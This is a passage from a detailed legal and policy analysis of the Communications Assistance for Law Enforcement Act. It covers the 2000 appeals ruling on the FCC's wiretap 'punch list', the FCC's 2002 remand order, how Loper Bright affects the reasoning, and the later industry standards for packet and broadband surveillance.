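But the court gave the drafters no authority over what the law means. Tatel wrote that J-STD-025 offers no guidance on Congress's intent. Engineers can explain what a switch can report and what it would cost to report more, but whether the Act requires a carrier to report it is a legal question. The companies that read the Act narrowly would have had to pay to comply with a broader reading.

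The parties interpreted this part of the ruling differently. According to the FCC, the cellular association argued that the agency had to begin by accepting industry's definitions, since nobody had challenged them as deficient. The Justice Department and the FBI said the court had only told the FCC to identify what was wrong with those definitions. The second interpretation fits the opinion better, because the court would hardly have invited a fuller explanation if the definitions already bound the FCC. Still, the remark about "no guidance" concerned only the first step of *Chevron*. The court did not say that an agency could ignore the drafters' technical judgment when choosing between possible readings.

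### Cost and the 45 percent

The court also faulted the FCC on cost, for which the agency had received very different estimates. The FCC recorded that the cellular association expected J-STD-025 alone to cost all carriers more than $4 billion, while the five manufacturers expected to earn $916 million from it. RCR Wireless reported that the manufacturers had not all supplied comparable data, and that some had counted revenue from a government buyout of their software.

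The court objected more to how the FCC used its cost estimate than to which estimate it chose. The agency had compared each capability's cost with that of the core standard and judged it "not so exorbitant." It had not compared that cost with the cost of getting the same information another way, and it had not explained how it measured cost-effectiveness or how telephone bills would change. Tatel asked whether a 90 percent increase would have been too much, a question the FCC's lawyer had answered at oral argument by saying, "I suppose it is a line-drawing exercise."

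The opinion also gives the actual increase as "more than 45 percent." That is the ratio of $414 million to $916 million, but $414 million was the estimate for everything on the punch list, and the FCC had refused three of the nine items. The manufacturers' estimates give these results:

| Capabilities counted | Estimated revenue | Increase over the core standard |
|---|---|---|
| All nine that the government requested | $414 million | 45 percent |
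| The six that the FCC adopted | $334 million | 36 percent |
| The four that the court vacated | $277 million | 30 percent |

Even the figure for the six is probably a little high, because the estimate for conference calls includes the part that the FCC rejected.

The court's figure thus overstates the cost of the four capabilities by about half. The error doesn't undermine the court's reasoning, because the FCC had no measure of what was too expensive and could not have justified 30 percent any better than 45, and because the comparison with other methods did not depend on the total. The error would matter more if the court had held that the punch list cost too much, which it did not.

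The FCC could have given the court at least a rough estimate of the effect on telephone bills to review. The Justice Department and the FBI had argued that the average monthly bill would rise very little even if the cellular association's worst-case figure was right and carriers passed on the whole cost over five years. About 100 million American households had telephones in late 2000, according to figures the FCC later cited. Spread over five years, $4 billion comes to about 67 cents a month per household, and the $277 million for the four capabilities comes to about 5 cents. These figures leave out business customers, and the manufacturers' estimates omit much of the carriers' own work.

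### Digits that carry a message

Dialed digit extraction was also defective because it would require a carrier to monitor the voice channel, decode all the digits a caller entered, and be able to deliver them under a pen register order. The FCC had worried that these digits could include bank account numbers. Tatel added voicemail passwords, prescription numbers entered to order medicine, and digits sent to a pager, which may be the message itself.

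The government argued that police with such an order could lawfully receive every digit, as long as they used reasonably available technology to avoid processing content. No court had ruled on this, and the judges thought the police might need a Title III order. They left the question open, but held that the FCC had to explain how its rule would protect communications the police had no authority to intercept.

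The FCC had rejected other methods, saying they would take time, shift costs to the police or make surveillance less efficient. Tatel answered that any privacy protection burdens the police to some extent, so a burden alone could not settle the matter. At oral argument, the FCC's lawyer said the agency had approached the privacy questions with "a little bit of hand wringing and worrying," but the court wanted the agency to give reasons.

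This account is slightly unfair to the FCC. The FCC had objected to one of the rejected methods partly because it would have sent whole conversations to officers with only a pen register order. It had also told the police to limit their search of the data channel. The opinion mentions neither point, though they probably would not have saved the rule. The flaws of another method don't justify the one the FCC chose, and an instruction to the police still leaves private digits with officers who have no authority to read them.

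### Why location survived

On location, the FCC had given reasons the court could follow. It cited the Act's exception for pen register orders and compared mobile telephones with fixed ones, whose numbers usually reveal where they are. The FCC's brief added that a mobile telephone sends signals to the nearest antenna when a call starts and ends, and that these signals are "signaling information" in the ordinary sense.

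The FCC had also dealt with privacy. It recognized that the police needed more than a pen register order to get location information, which the Justice Department conceded in its brief, and it had refused the New York police's request for more precise tracking. Judge Tatel called the FCC's decision "both reasoned and reasonable."

The opinion treats even a pen register order as insufficient for obtaining cell-site information, so RCR Wireless was wrong to report that the ruling let the police obtain it without a court order. The court did not say what would be sufficient. CDT's *Court Rejects FBI Claims for Added Wiretap Features* (2000) noted this gap and called on Congress to require probable cause.

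The FCC's poor cost analysis did not affect the court's ruling on location, because industry had put location in J-STD-025. That is a fair answer to carriers' objections about cost, since their own industry had approved the standard, but a weaker answer to residential ratepayers. The Act also requires the FCC to minimize ratepayers' costs, and they had no vote on the standard.

It also left the privacy groups with a weaker case against a capability that industry had accepted than against one the FBI wanted to add. They could use the carriers' cost evidence against the punch list, and the FCC had to find a defect in the standard before adding anything. They had no cost argument against the location capability, and because they were the ones asking for a change, they had to show that the standard was defective. When industry and the police both accept an intrusive capability, objectors have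 to win on privacy or on the meaning of the statute.

### Packet data and the limits of the order

The carriers said they could not separate a packet's header, which carries the address, from its body. The FBI said police equipment could record only the header. The FCC had let carriers deliver whole packets while TIA studied the problem.

The court upheld the FCC's decision on packet data. Everyone agreed that packet headers contain call-identifying information, so the dispute over that term's definition did not matter here. The FCC had considered privacy and asked for more work on it. The cost objection failed for the same reason it had failed for location information, although the court's reasoning is less convincing for packets. The FCC's final rules listed packet data alongside the six punch list capabilities that carriers "shall provide" by September 2001. Packet data was therefore arguably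 the FCC's requirement as well as industry's, in which case the agency's duty to control costs should have applied.

The court then removed much of the danger that the privacy groups saw in the packet requirement. Tatel wrote that the FCC was "simply mistaken" to assume that officers with a pen register order might receive the body of a packet until TIA found a solution. CALEA does not authorize the FCC or industry to change what the police must show to obtain packets that still contain their content. Carriers must be able to deliver whole packets, but they need not give the police anything the police have no authority to receive.

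The court said that CALEA had not lowered the legal standard, but it did not rule on the FBI's claim that its equipment could take in a whole packet and record only the header. CDT took the ruling to mean that the government would need wiretap authority whenever packets mixed addresses with content, a natural reading that goes slightly further than the opinion. CDT also thought the ruling cast doubt on Carnivore, an FBI program that searched e-mail traffic for routing information. A carrier that could not separate addresses from content still had no clear instructions for a pen register order.

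### What Loper Bright changes

The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* on June 28, 2024. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Administrative Procedure Act requires judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. Even an ambiguous statute has a best reading, and a court must find it. Judges may consider the agency's view, giving it weight according to how thorough, well reasoned and consistent it is.

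Most of the 2000 decision does not depend on *Chevron*. The court vacated the four capabilities because the FCC had not given adequate reasons, and said it therefore did not need to consider deference. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* explains that judges still review agencies' reasoning after *Loper Bright*, so the holdings on the unexplained terms, on cost and on the privacy of dialed digits would stand. So would the requirement that the FCC identify a deficiency, which the court derived from section 107 without deference. The packet ruling would probably stand too, because nobody disputed that headers are call-identifying information.

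The ruling on location is less certain, because the court asked whether the FCC's reading was reasonable, and today it would have to ask whether that reading was the best one. But Roberts wrote that when courts relied on *Chevron* to hold a specific agency action lawful, those holdings remain precedent. The location ruling is probably such a holding, so a challenger would need a better reason to overturn it than the end of *Chevron*.

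The meaning of "origin," "direction," "destination" and "termination" is the question most affected, because a court could no longer find the words ambiguous and then defer to the FCC. The features of the Act that Tatel pointed out all favor a meaning broader than telephone numbers, so a court would probably reject industry's definitions. It would be much harder to decide how broad the best meaning is, because the Act gives little guidance on a busy signal or a party on hold. When the FCC wrote new definitions in 2002, it invoked the considerable deference that agencies received under the second step of *Chevron*. An agency writing definitions now would have to persuade the court that they were right.

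The FCC would keep its discretion over matters that Congress left to it. Roberts gave "appropriate" and "reasonable" as examples of words that leave an agency some flexibility. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *After Chevron* (2024), *Chevron* deference never concerned an agency's authority to set standards under an express delegation from Congress. Section 107(b) lets the FCC establish technical requirements by rule and provide a reasonable time for the transition. The FCC can therefore probably still set the eight-second limit for delivering messages and the compliance dates, provided it explains its decisions. Its discretion over the meaning of "reasonably available" is less clear. "Reasonably" suggests flexibility, but the phrase is part of the carriers' duties in section 103, and Congress did not expressly tell the FCC to define it.

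A court today might pay more attention to industry's definitions than the court did in 2000. A judge looking for the best reading of a technical term may want to know how engineers use it, and J-STD-025 is some evidence of that. It is not strong evidence of what Congress meant in 1994, because TIA published the definitions three years later, during a dispute with the FBI over the same words.

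## How the FCC restored the four capabilities in 2002

The court left the FCC free to restore the four punch list capabilities if it could explain why CALEA required them. In October 2000 the FCC asked for new comments. Thirteen parties responded, and CDT was the only privacy group among them. In its order on remand of April 5, 2002, the FCC restored all four capabilities. It gave carriers until June 30 to provide them, along with the two that nobody had challenged.

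### Callers, numbers and places

J-STD-025 defined a call's origin as the caller's number, and it defined the other three key terms as numbers too. The FCC said this confused a thing with the information that identifies it. CALEA covers information that "identifies" the origin of a communication, so the origin must be the caller, and the number is one way to identify the caller.

The FCC also faulted the definitions for assuming that a call always ends with a person. A call can end at a switch, which is not a party and has no directory number. The new definitions follow industry's closely but refer to a party or place instead of a number.

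Suppose Ann calls a suspect, and Bob calls him while they are talking. The suspect puts Ann on hold and answers Bob:

| Term | The FCC's definition | Ann's call | Bob's call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | "a party initiating a call" or "a place from which a call is initiated" | Ann | Bob |
| Destination | "a party or place to which a call is being made" | The suspect | The suspect |
| Direction | The party or place to which someone redirects a call, or from which it came | None, since nobody forwarded the call | None |
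| Termination | "a party or place at the end of a communication path" | The suspect's switch | The suspect |

If the suspect goes back to Ann, the two terminations swap. A message reporting the hold identifies that change, so the FCC counted the message as call-identifying information. The FCC took the example from a diagram in J-STD-025 itself, which shows the held party's connection ending at the switch.

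The FCC applied the same reasoning to ringing and busy tones, which Judge Tatel had said it failed to explain. It said that until somebody answers, the caller's connection ends at the equipment that generates the tone, so the police can tell from the tone where the connection stopped.

The FCC's point about places mattered more than its point about numbers. A standards body could stop confusing callers with their numbers by rewording a sentence, without giving the police anything new. A hold or a busy tone counts as call-identifying information only because a termination can now be a place inside the network. The diagram gave the FCC a reasonable basis for that reading, but an engineer can draw a line ending at a switch without meaning that the call terminates there in the sense Congress meant.

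The cellular association objected that call waiting involves two calls, each with one origin and one termination, and that switching between them creates no new origin or termination. It said that giving those terms several meanings made a mockery of statutory interpretation. CDT pointed out that a subscriber can turn on call forwarding when there is no call. The FCC answered that the activation signal gives information about where a forwarded call goes, but it did not say which communication the signal identifies if nobody ever calls.

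The government had asked for broader definitions, based on any use of a carrier's equipment to send, receive or direct a communication. The FCC rejected them because it doubted that anyone could convert them into network capabilities. But it accepted much of the government's historical argument. On an analog line, a pen register had picked up ringing, busy signals and presses of the flash hook, and the FCC thought it implausible that CALEA would give the police less than they already received. This argument supports requiring the signals better than it supports requiring the party messages, because the government conceded that in the past it had only inferred from indirect evidence that someone was on hold or had left a call.

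### The carriers' case for deference

Most commenters wanted to keep industry's definitions. AT&T argued that Congress had designed section 107 to bring in engineers from many carriers and manufacturers, and that the FCC would risk ignoring their expertise if it found the standard deficient. The United States Telecom Association urged the FCC to "defer to the experts."

The *Remand Reply Comments of Department of Justice and Federal Bureau of Investigation* (2000) answered that this argument confused technical expertise with legal expertise, and added that industry's views of the law were self-interested.

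The FCC also refused to defer, saying that nothing in CALEA required it to and that Congress had brought it in to settle disputes that industry and other interested parties could not settle themselves. It could not do that job if it had to accept one side's expertise. It gave no weight to the number of commenters who supported the standard, calling "rulemaking by head count" arbitrary.

This is convincing on the meaning of "termination," but some of the carriers' objections were about engineering. BellSouth said that in some switches a separate module detects the subject's signals, and that passing them to the main processor might require fundamental changes. The FCC replied only that the signals must be processed at the carrier's access point. The government gave a better answer, that Lucent, Nortel and Siemens had already agreed to build the capabilities, so the companies that design switches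 evidently saw no serious obstacle.

### A comparison with nothing to compare

Tatel had criticized the FCC for not comparing the punch list with other ways of getting the same information. The FCC now said the most useful test of "cost-effective" was to compare two or more methods and find the cheapest. It would consider alternatives that commenters proposed but would not look for others. If it had nothing to compare, it would consider other evidence about the burden on carriers.

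It never made a comparison. For three of the capabilities, it found that nobody had proposed another way to get all the information. For dialed digits it rejected each proposed alternative on grounds other than cost. It then found all four cost-effective for these reasons:

1. The government was paying for much of the software.
2. Most carriers could install it during routine upgrades.
3. Five manufacturers had put all six punch list capabilities in a single upgrade, so leaving one out might save nothing.
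4. Carriers could recover some of their costs through the fees they charged for each wiretap.
5. Carriers did not have to pay to change most equipment that they had installed by the start of 1995.

These are good reasons to think that carriers would pay less than they feared, but they do not show that the capabilities were cheap. Government payments move the cost from carriers to taxpayers. That does not reduce the cost as defined in one of the federal laws that the FCC cited in support of its test. That law, on commercial space services, counts "all related direct and indirect costs."

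WorldCom had argued that at some point a capability becomes too expensive, but the FCC still did not say where that point was. In 1999 it had treated cost as part of deciding whether information was "reasonably available." In 2002 it said that the cost of the tone decoders needed for dialed digits belonged under section 107(b), where it considered cost "in a relative, not an absolute, sense." But it had found no acceptable alternatives, so it had no other cost to compare with that of the decoders.

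### Which customers count

CALEA requires the FCC to minimize the cost to "residential ratepayers," which the FCC interpreted to mean wireline customers only. In the House debate, Representative Edward Markey had referred to rates for "basic residential telephone service." In late 1994, about 94 million households had telephones, compared with 24 million wireless subscribers. CALEA's provisions on recovering costs through telephone rates also applied only to wireline carriers.

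As a reading of what Congress meant in 1994, this is sensible. But by the end of 2000 there were more wireless subscribers than households with telephones, and the wireless share of the manufacturers' estimate for the four capabilities was the larger one. The FCC worked out the charge for both groups anyway, assuming that carriers passed on the whole amount:

| | Wireline households | Wireless subscribers |
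|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers' estimate | $117 million | $159 million |
| One-time charge | About $1.20 | About $1.45 |
| Monthly charge over five years, at 6 percent interest | 2.3 to 2.4 cents | 2.8 cents |
| Monthly charge over two years, at 12 percent interest | 5.6 to 5.7 cents | 6.8 cents |

This was the analysis of telephone bills that the court had found missing, and the most persuasive part of the order on cost. The estimates omit some of the carriers' own spending. BellSouth alone expected to pay between $193 million and $286 million for all six capabilities, though the government called that figure unsubstantiated. But even if the true cost were ten times the manufacturers' estimate, the wireline charge would be less than 60 cents a month.

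Charges can be much higher than the average in rural areas, where fewer customers share the cost. The FCC admitted this but said the Act did not require everyone to pay the same. Commissioner Michael Copps, who supported the order, wrote separately that he remained concerned about the cost to residential customers and rural carriers.

### Dialed digits and the off switch

In 1999 the FCC assumed that a pen register order was enough to obtain every digit a suspect keyed in after his call connected. In 2002 it declined to say what kind of order the police needed. It treated what a carrier's equipment must be able to do as a separate question from when the police may use it.

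The FCC again held that the number a caller keys in to complete a calling-card call identifies the call's destination. Carriers repeated their objection that the local company does not use that number to route the call. The FCC replied that a local company often uses only the area code to route an ordinary long-distance call, so by the carriers' reasoning the company could refuse to give the police the other seven digits.

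There still seemed to be no technology that could separate telephone numbers from private codes. The FCC therefore required carriers to be able both to extract all the digits and to turn the extraction off without losing the other capabilities. A court would decide in each case which order the police needed, and the police would have to persuade it that a pen register order was enough. A carrier that doubted such an order was enough could decline to hand over the digits.

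CDT relied on *Brown v. Waddell* (1995), in which a federal appeals court held that police could not use a pen register order to operate a "clone" pager, which receives the same messages as the suspect's pager. The FCC answered that messages sent to a pager are always content, while dialed digits are a mixture of content and non-content. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't settle what the police must show to get the mixture.

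The FCC would not treat a Title III order as an alternative to the capability, because doing so would assume that a pen register order was not enough. Its refusal to decide that legal question also obscured whether the capability, the most expensive item on the punch list, was worth its price. If courts were to require a Title III order, the capability would add little, because agents could already receive the whole call and decode the tones themselves.

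The off switch is an improvement on the 1999 rule, which relied on the police to ignore digits they had no right to read. But it works only if a judge or a carrier raises the issue. The suspect will not know about the order, and a carrier may see little reason to resist it. Copps would have preferred technology that gave the police only the call-identifying digits, but he thought the FCC had made the best choice available.

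### The PATRIOT Act and September 11

The comment period closed in December 2000, and the FCC issued its order sixteen months later. Between those dates, the September 11, 2001 attacks occurred and Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which widened the legal definition of a pen register to cover "dialing, routing, addressing, or signaling information."

The FCC used the new definition to answer the argument that carriers would have to build capabilities that pen register law barred the police from using. This was a good answer for surveillance after 2001, but a law passed that year is poor evidence of what Congress meant in 1994. The FCC was more cautious about dialed digits, where the Act might have mattered most. It wrote in a footnote that it did not know whether the Act would affect the scope of pen register orders.

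In its discussion of cost, the FCC wrote that catching a single terrorist in time could save countless lives and billions of dollars, and cited estimates that the September 11 attacks had cost insurers between $30 billion and $70 billion. It thought this example supported giving less weight to the absolute cost. But it said it was not accepting or rejecting any capability solely on a cost-benefit analysis, because Congress had already weighed costs and benefits in passing CALEA.

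The FCC offered no evidence that a busy signal or a party message would have helped anyone find the hijackers, and the reasoning behind its example would also justify the three capabilities it had refused in 1999. The order did not depend on the example, because the FCC had other grounds for each of its findings on cost.

### The standard that came out before the ruling

The industry revised its standard without waiting for the court to rule. TIA lists the revised version, J-STD-025-A, as published on May 1, 2000, about two weeks before the judges heard the case. It contained all six capabilities the FCC had ordered, so the standard still included the four that the court vacated in August.

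The drafters first considered withdrawing J-STD-025-A. Susan Miller headed the Alliance for Telecommunications Industry Solutions, which sponsored Committee T1, the co-publisher of J-STD-025. Miller (2000), in *CALEA Legal Summit Scheduled September 14 in Washington, DC*, listed a working group's proposals to rescind J-STD-025-A, notify every company that had a copy, and start a new revision for the two capabilities the court had left in place.

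By the next winter, part of the industry preferred to wait for the FCC to rule. In *Re ballot of J-STD-025A*, Chatterjee (2001) told TIA that his Committee T1 subcommittee had suspended all work on the document until the ruling, and recommended that TIA not hold another vote. TIA grayed out the vacated material in August 2001, according to the revision history in a later draft. The sections on the four capabilities were still in the draft in February 2002, so the text was ready when the FCC restored those capabilities.

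The standards catalog Techstreet lists an ANSI edition of J-STD-025-A from April 2003. In June 2004 the FCC told carriers they could comply with CALEA by following J-STD-025-A.

By waiting, the engineers avoided writing a standard that the FCC might soon overrule. But during the remand, industry representatives defended the old definitions instead of offering better ones, and the FCC wrote the replacements.

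### Software the government had already bought

Manufacturers had a strong reason to keep the disputed capabilities because the government was paying for them. Attorney General Janet Reno told a congressional panel that her department was close to a deal to license one manufacturer's CALEA software and give it to carriers at no charge, according to RCR Wireless' *DOJ TO PROVIDE CALEA-COMPLIANT SOLUTION*. *Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2004), an audit of the FBI's work by the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, dates the first agreement, with Nortel, to 1998. Lucent, Motorola, Siemens and AG Communications Systems also signed agreements, and by November 2003 the FBI had spent or committed about $450 million, mostly on these licenses.

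Nortel's licenses cost $101.8 million, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2002). The auditors could not say whether that was reasonable, because the FBI had not obtained adequate cost data. Some evidence suggests that the government got a discount. In 1999 five manufacturers had expected to earn $1.25 billion from the core standard and the six capabilities, almost three times what the FBI paid in total. But that estimate included some hardware, and the manufacturers may not have been the same five that the FBI paid.

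In April 2001, the government told the FCC that its agreements covered the switch types that made up about 90 percent of switches in use. Each agreement provided software for J-STD-025 and all six punch list capabilities, so the government had paid manufacturers to develop the four capabilities while the law on them was unsettled. It then cited the agreements as proof that the capabilities were feasible and cheap for carriers, and the FCC relied on the agreements when it found the capabilities cost-effective.

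The cellular association warned the FCC that the agreements might lead some carriers to adopt every punch list capability before anyone had determined whether the capabilities were lawful. The FCC did not respond to this warning, though it did answer the association's separate complaint that the agreements might treat carriers unequally.

The agreements made it much easier to rule for the government, though the FCC still had to show that each capability delivered call-identifying information. A decision against the punch list would have saved carriers little money and left the government with software it had paid for but could not require anyone to use. An agency with enough money can influence an industry standard without a vote on the drafting committee by paying manufacturers to build what it wants.

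Carriers kept some control, because most of the software let them turn individual capabilities off. According to a table that the United States Telecom Association gave the FCC, four manufacturers had included all six capabilities on six major switches. Carriers could disable each capability separately on five of the switches, and all but the party messages on the sixth, Nortel's DMS-100. All six switches therefore already had the toggle that the FCC required for dialed digits.

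### What the court victory changed

The new deadline gave carriers nine months beyond September 30, 2001, the date by which the 1999 order had required them to provide the capabilities. Many carriers got even more time. In June 2004 the FCC said that provisional extensions for the punch list would expire at the end of that month, and that it then expected every carrier to comply. The court caused only part of the delay, because the FCC also gave extensions to carriers that agreed on an installation schedule with the FBI.

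Industry ended up worse off on the definitions. The court's demand for an explanation led the FCC to replace the number-based definitions, which it had left alone in 1999. The FCC (2005) rules still contained the new definition of "termination."

Telephone subscribers probably gained the most, because carriers now had to be able to withhold the digits they keyed in.

Nobody seems to have asked a court to review the 2002 order. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General blamed carriers' legal challenges for much of the delay in carrying out CALEA, but its history of the standards dispute ends with that order and mentions no appeal. The carriers would have had less to gain from a second case because the FCC had now explained its decision, courts still deferred to agencies under *Chevron*, and the government had paid for most of the software.

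Even so, carriers were slow to use it. The auditors' figures show a large gap between the switches that the agreements covered and those that were ready for a wiretap:

| | Wireline | Wireless |
|---|---|---|
| Switches with the software installed | 42 percent | 85 percent |
| FBI's estimate of how much carriers had activated | 10 to 20 percent | 50 percent on equipment from before 1995, 90 percent on newer equipment |

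The audit describes the activation estimates as shares of all equipment in one place and as shares of the installed software in another, so the true rates may be even lower. The estimates also cover CALEA software in general, not just the punch list. Still, they suggest that the cellular association's fear was mostly unfounded for wireline companies, which had activated little of the software even after the FCC ruled.

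The FBI blamed the carriers, and in April 2003 it refused to support requests by Verizon, BellSouth and SBC for more time. But it could not show the auditors how many wiretaps had failed because of the delay. *The Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act*, a later audit by the same office, repeated the activation estimates. It also found that neither the FBI nor the FCC knew the actual rate of compliance, because carriers did not have to report it.

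## How the safe harbor worked for Internet traffic and network security

J-STD-025 was designed around telephone calls. In 1999 the FCC let carriers hand over whole packets while TIA looked for a way to separate addresses from content. The appeals court left that arrangement in place.

### Why packets are harder than telephone calls

The switch that serves a telephone caller has to read the dialed number to connect the call, so it already has the destination. On the Internet, several companies may share this work, and each reads a different part of the packet.

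Suppose a suspect buys his broadband line from one company and his Internet telephone service from another. The FCC's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking and Declaratory Ruling* (2004) explained where the information about his calls would be:

| Part of the packet | What it contains | What reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Data link layer | Hardware addresses | Switches and bridges |
| Network layer | The Internet addresses the packet comes from and is going to | Routers |
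| Higher layers | Port addresses, the two ends of a session, and when it starts and stops | The users' own devices and gateways |

The broadband company reads only as much of each packet as it needs to route it. The number the suspect is calling is deeper in the packet, so to find it the company would have to search data that it treats as content and otherwise has no reason to examine. The telephone service can supply the number much more easily because it uses the number to connect the call.

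Calling cards had raised a similar problem, but the local telephone company had to decode only keypad tones. A broadband company in the same position would have to recognize the signals of every service its customers used, and those services change often.

CALEA's definitions are also harder to apply to Internet traffic. In an Internet phone call, a packet's destination could be the phone service's server or the person the suspect is calling. The FCC listed information that the police might seek from a broadband company, including a customer's session times and assigned Internet address, and the source and destination of each packet. It also listed new or changed logins and passwords, though a password does not identify where a communication came from or went.

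### What TIA reported

TIA invited companies and associations that worked with packet technology to two meetings in 2000. Peter Musgrove of AT&T Wireless chaired the first, in Las Vegas, according to Committee T1's *Report of the CALEA Packet Surveillance JEM* (2000). The FBI took part in both, and at the second it gave the first public demonstration of Carnivore, its e-mail surveillance program.

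TIA's *surveillance technology*, a web page about the program, describes how Carnivore monitored every packet passing through a router and searched for items such as a particular e-mail address. FBI engineers constantly modified it to recognize new protocols. Carnivore weakened the argument that nobody could pick addresses out of a stream of packets. But it found them by running everyone's traffic through an FBI machine, as the privacy groups had feared.

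TIA sent the FCC an 89-page report on September 29, 2000, a day before the deadline. TIA wrote in a brief summary that its experts had identified the feasibility of giving data from the various packet technologies to the police. The report was a study and did not give carriers a standard to build to. Industry then waited for the FCC to comment or act.

In the end the standards bodies went ahead themselves. In September 2001 a TIA group wrote to the chair of the committee that sets standards for local computer networks about a new joint project. The letter, TIA (2001), gives the project's purpose as refining the packet surveillance in J-STD-025-A. The result was J-STD-025-B, one of several packet standards that the FCC later listed:

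| Standard | Who wrote it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| J-STD-025 (1997) and J-STD-025-A (2000) | TIA and Committee T1 | The content of packets, without separate call-identifying information |
| J-STD-025-B (2003) | TIA and the Alliance for Telecommunications Industry Solutions (ATIS), the sponsor of Committee T1 | Call-identifying information for Internet access on cdma2000, a type of wireless network; refers to other standards for other networks |
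| T1.678 (2004) | ATIS | Internet telephone calls on wireline networks |
| T1.724 (2004) | ATIS | Internet access and calls on UMTS, a competing type of wireless network |
| PacketCable Electronic Surveillance Specification (1999, revised through 2005) | CableLabs, a consortium of cable operators | Internet telephone calls on cable networks |

Each standard covers particular technologies, so a carrier has to find the one that fits its network. The FCC noted that even the content rules in the J-STD-025 series named certain protocols and left it unclear whether the rules applied to others, such as Ethernet. A carrier using an unlisted protocol might have no safe harbor.

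### Were the packet standards too weak?

In March 2004 the Justice Department, the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration asked the FCC to decide which Internet services CALEA covered and to set deadlines for them. They also called the published packet standards deficient because industry had refused to provide the same capability for packets as for ordinary calls.

The FCC responded that August by proposing to apply CALEA to companies that provide broadband over their own facilities, on the theory that broadband had replaced the local telephone service people once used to dial in to the Internet. It also proposed to cover Internet telephone services that can reach any ordinary telephone, but not e-mail storage or web browsing.

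The FCC then asked whether the packet standards were so deficient that carriers should not be able to rely on them as safe harbors. The question was odd because the FCC acknowledged in the same passage that carriers could rely on a standard until the agency acted on a petition. The police had asked for a rulemaking on many subjects but had not filed a deficiency petition against any packet standard.

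The FCC identified three disputes over what the standards left out:

1. None of the newer standards required carriers to isolate digits that a caller keys in after an Internet call connects. The FCC had required this capability for ordinary calls.
2. T1.724, and one option in T1.678, let carriers send the police copies of the network's own messages. The police wanted carriers to translate them into a common format like that of J-STD-025.
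3. The police wanted information from the higher layers of every packet a suspect sent or received on the new wireless networks. Nortel, a manufacturer, listed this among its "thorny" technical issues.

TIA defended its standard by arguing that CALEA's requirements depend on the technology, so the same service does not have to produce the same information on every network. It wrote the standard for network platforms instead of particular services because services change faster, and a standard for each would soon be out of date. A platform standard could specify information that a carrier could extract without analyzing more of a packet than processing the packet required.

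This is a good engineering reason, but it brought back the "call processing" limit that the FCC had rejected for telephone calls in 1999. Under TIA's approach to packets, a carrier's duty would again depend largely on what its equipment already needed to read.

The FCC also asked who could write a safe-harbor standard. It noted that any group could apparently publish requirements and claim that they qualified. It considered recognizing only ANSI-accredited organizations, but that might have excluded CableLabs, whose format the police preferred. CableLabs had revised its specification in response to the FBI's comments.

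Carriers could also hire an outside company to do the work. In what the FCC called the "trusted third party" approach, a carrier could send all of a suspect's packets to a service bureau, which would analyze them and give the police only what their order allowed. VeriSign and Fiducianet already sold such services.

Such companies weakened the case for reading "reasonably available" narrowly. If a service bureau could extract the number from an Internet call, a broadband company could no longer easily claim that the number was unavailable. The FCC initially took this view, which would have made a carrier's duty depend on what it could buy.

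### The 2006 order

In September 2005, the FCC decided, largely as it had proposed, that CALEA covered broadband companies with their own facilities and Internet telephone services connected to the ordinary telephone network. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld that decision in *American Council on Education v. FCC* (2006). These companies therefore needed either a standard or their own method of complying.

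The FCC left it to the standards bodies to work out what those companies had to provide. In its *Second Report and Order and Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2006), it said it would be premature to step in unless someone filed a deficiency petition. It expected the standards bodies to define "call-identifying information" for the Internet and to decide when that information was reasonably available. The FCC had proposed that information was not reasonably available if a company would have to significantly modify its network to provide it, and it expected the standards bodies to decide what counted as a significant modification.

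The FCC relied heavily on the court's 2000 decision that the agency must identify a deficiency before changing an industry standard. It reasoned that writing definitions before any standards body had offered its own would be at least as disruptive as changing a standard without identifying a deficiency. This is a cautious reading of the decision, since the court had criticized the FCC for failing to explain itself and had not forbidden it to interpret the Act. But without a petition, the FCC had no clear authority under section 107(b) to write technical requirements anyway.

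The police did not object. The Justice Department told the FCC that the standards process and deficiency petitions were the proper way to resolve technical disputes, and carriers agreed. No commenter identified a specific deficiency in any packet standard, even though the FCC had asked them to and the police had called the standards deficient in 2004. The department may have wanted the new companies covered before it reopened the argument about what they must provide.

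The order gave industry considerable control over its own obligations. A standards body can save its members money by defining "significant modification" broadly, which leaves the police with less information. The FCC was reassured that the bodies' meetings were "generally open to all interested parties," including the police. TIA's meetings were also largely open when it drafted J-STD-025, but only companies voted on the final version.

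The agency also refused to say which organizations could write a safe harbor, because there were too many technologies and too many groups working on them. The Justice Department had suggested accepting any generally recognized body. Anyone who doubted a group's qualifications could raise the issue in a petition.

The FCC gave up its initial view on third parties. Carriers could hire a service bureau but remained responsible for timely delivery and for their customers' privacy. According to the FCC's *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act and Broadband Access and Services* (2006), the official summary of the order, the standards bodies would decide to what extent a service bureau's abilities made information reasonably available. The Justice Department and many companies had agreed that those abilities should not determine whether information was reasonably available.

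### A deadline without a standard

The FCC was much stricter about timing, requiring all the newly covered companies to comply by May 14, 2007, whether or not a standard existed for their technology. A satellite industry group had asked for a year to comply once standards were ready. The FCC refused, though it admitted that standards bodies had not yet written standards for newer kinds of broadband, especially for call-identifying information. It expected carriers to comply using existing standards for older technologies, using software, or using probes placed in their networks.

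Companies could rarely get more time to comply, because CALEA allows extensions only for equipment installed before October 25, 1998, which excluded most packet services. A company could still ask the FCC to find that compliance was not reasonably achievable, but it had to show sustained efforts to develop a solution. If no standard existed, the FCC expected the company to have tried to develop its own.

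This gave industry a good reason to finish its standards, but it was hard on small companies, which told the FCC that manufacturers would not design equipment for them until a larger customer wanted it. Companies that can't afford their own engineers and lawyers benefit most from a safe harbor, but they usually have the least influence over when a standard appears.

The FCC also required the newly covered companies to report on their progress, and claimed the power to enforce CALEA directly as well as through the courts. Before then, outsiders had little way to check whether carriers complied. In Route Fifty's *Carriers prep for packet tapping* (2002), an FCC official called the status of individual carriers "very sensitive information," because the police did not want it widely known which carriers could perform the new kinds of wiretap. This secrecy also makes it hard for the public to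 tell whether a standard is working.

### The petition against J-STD-025-B

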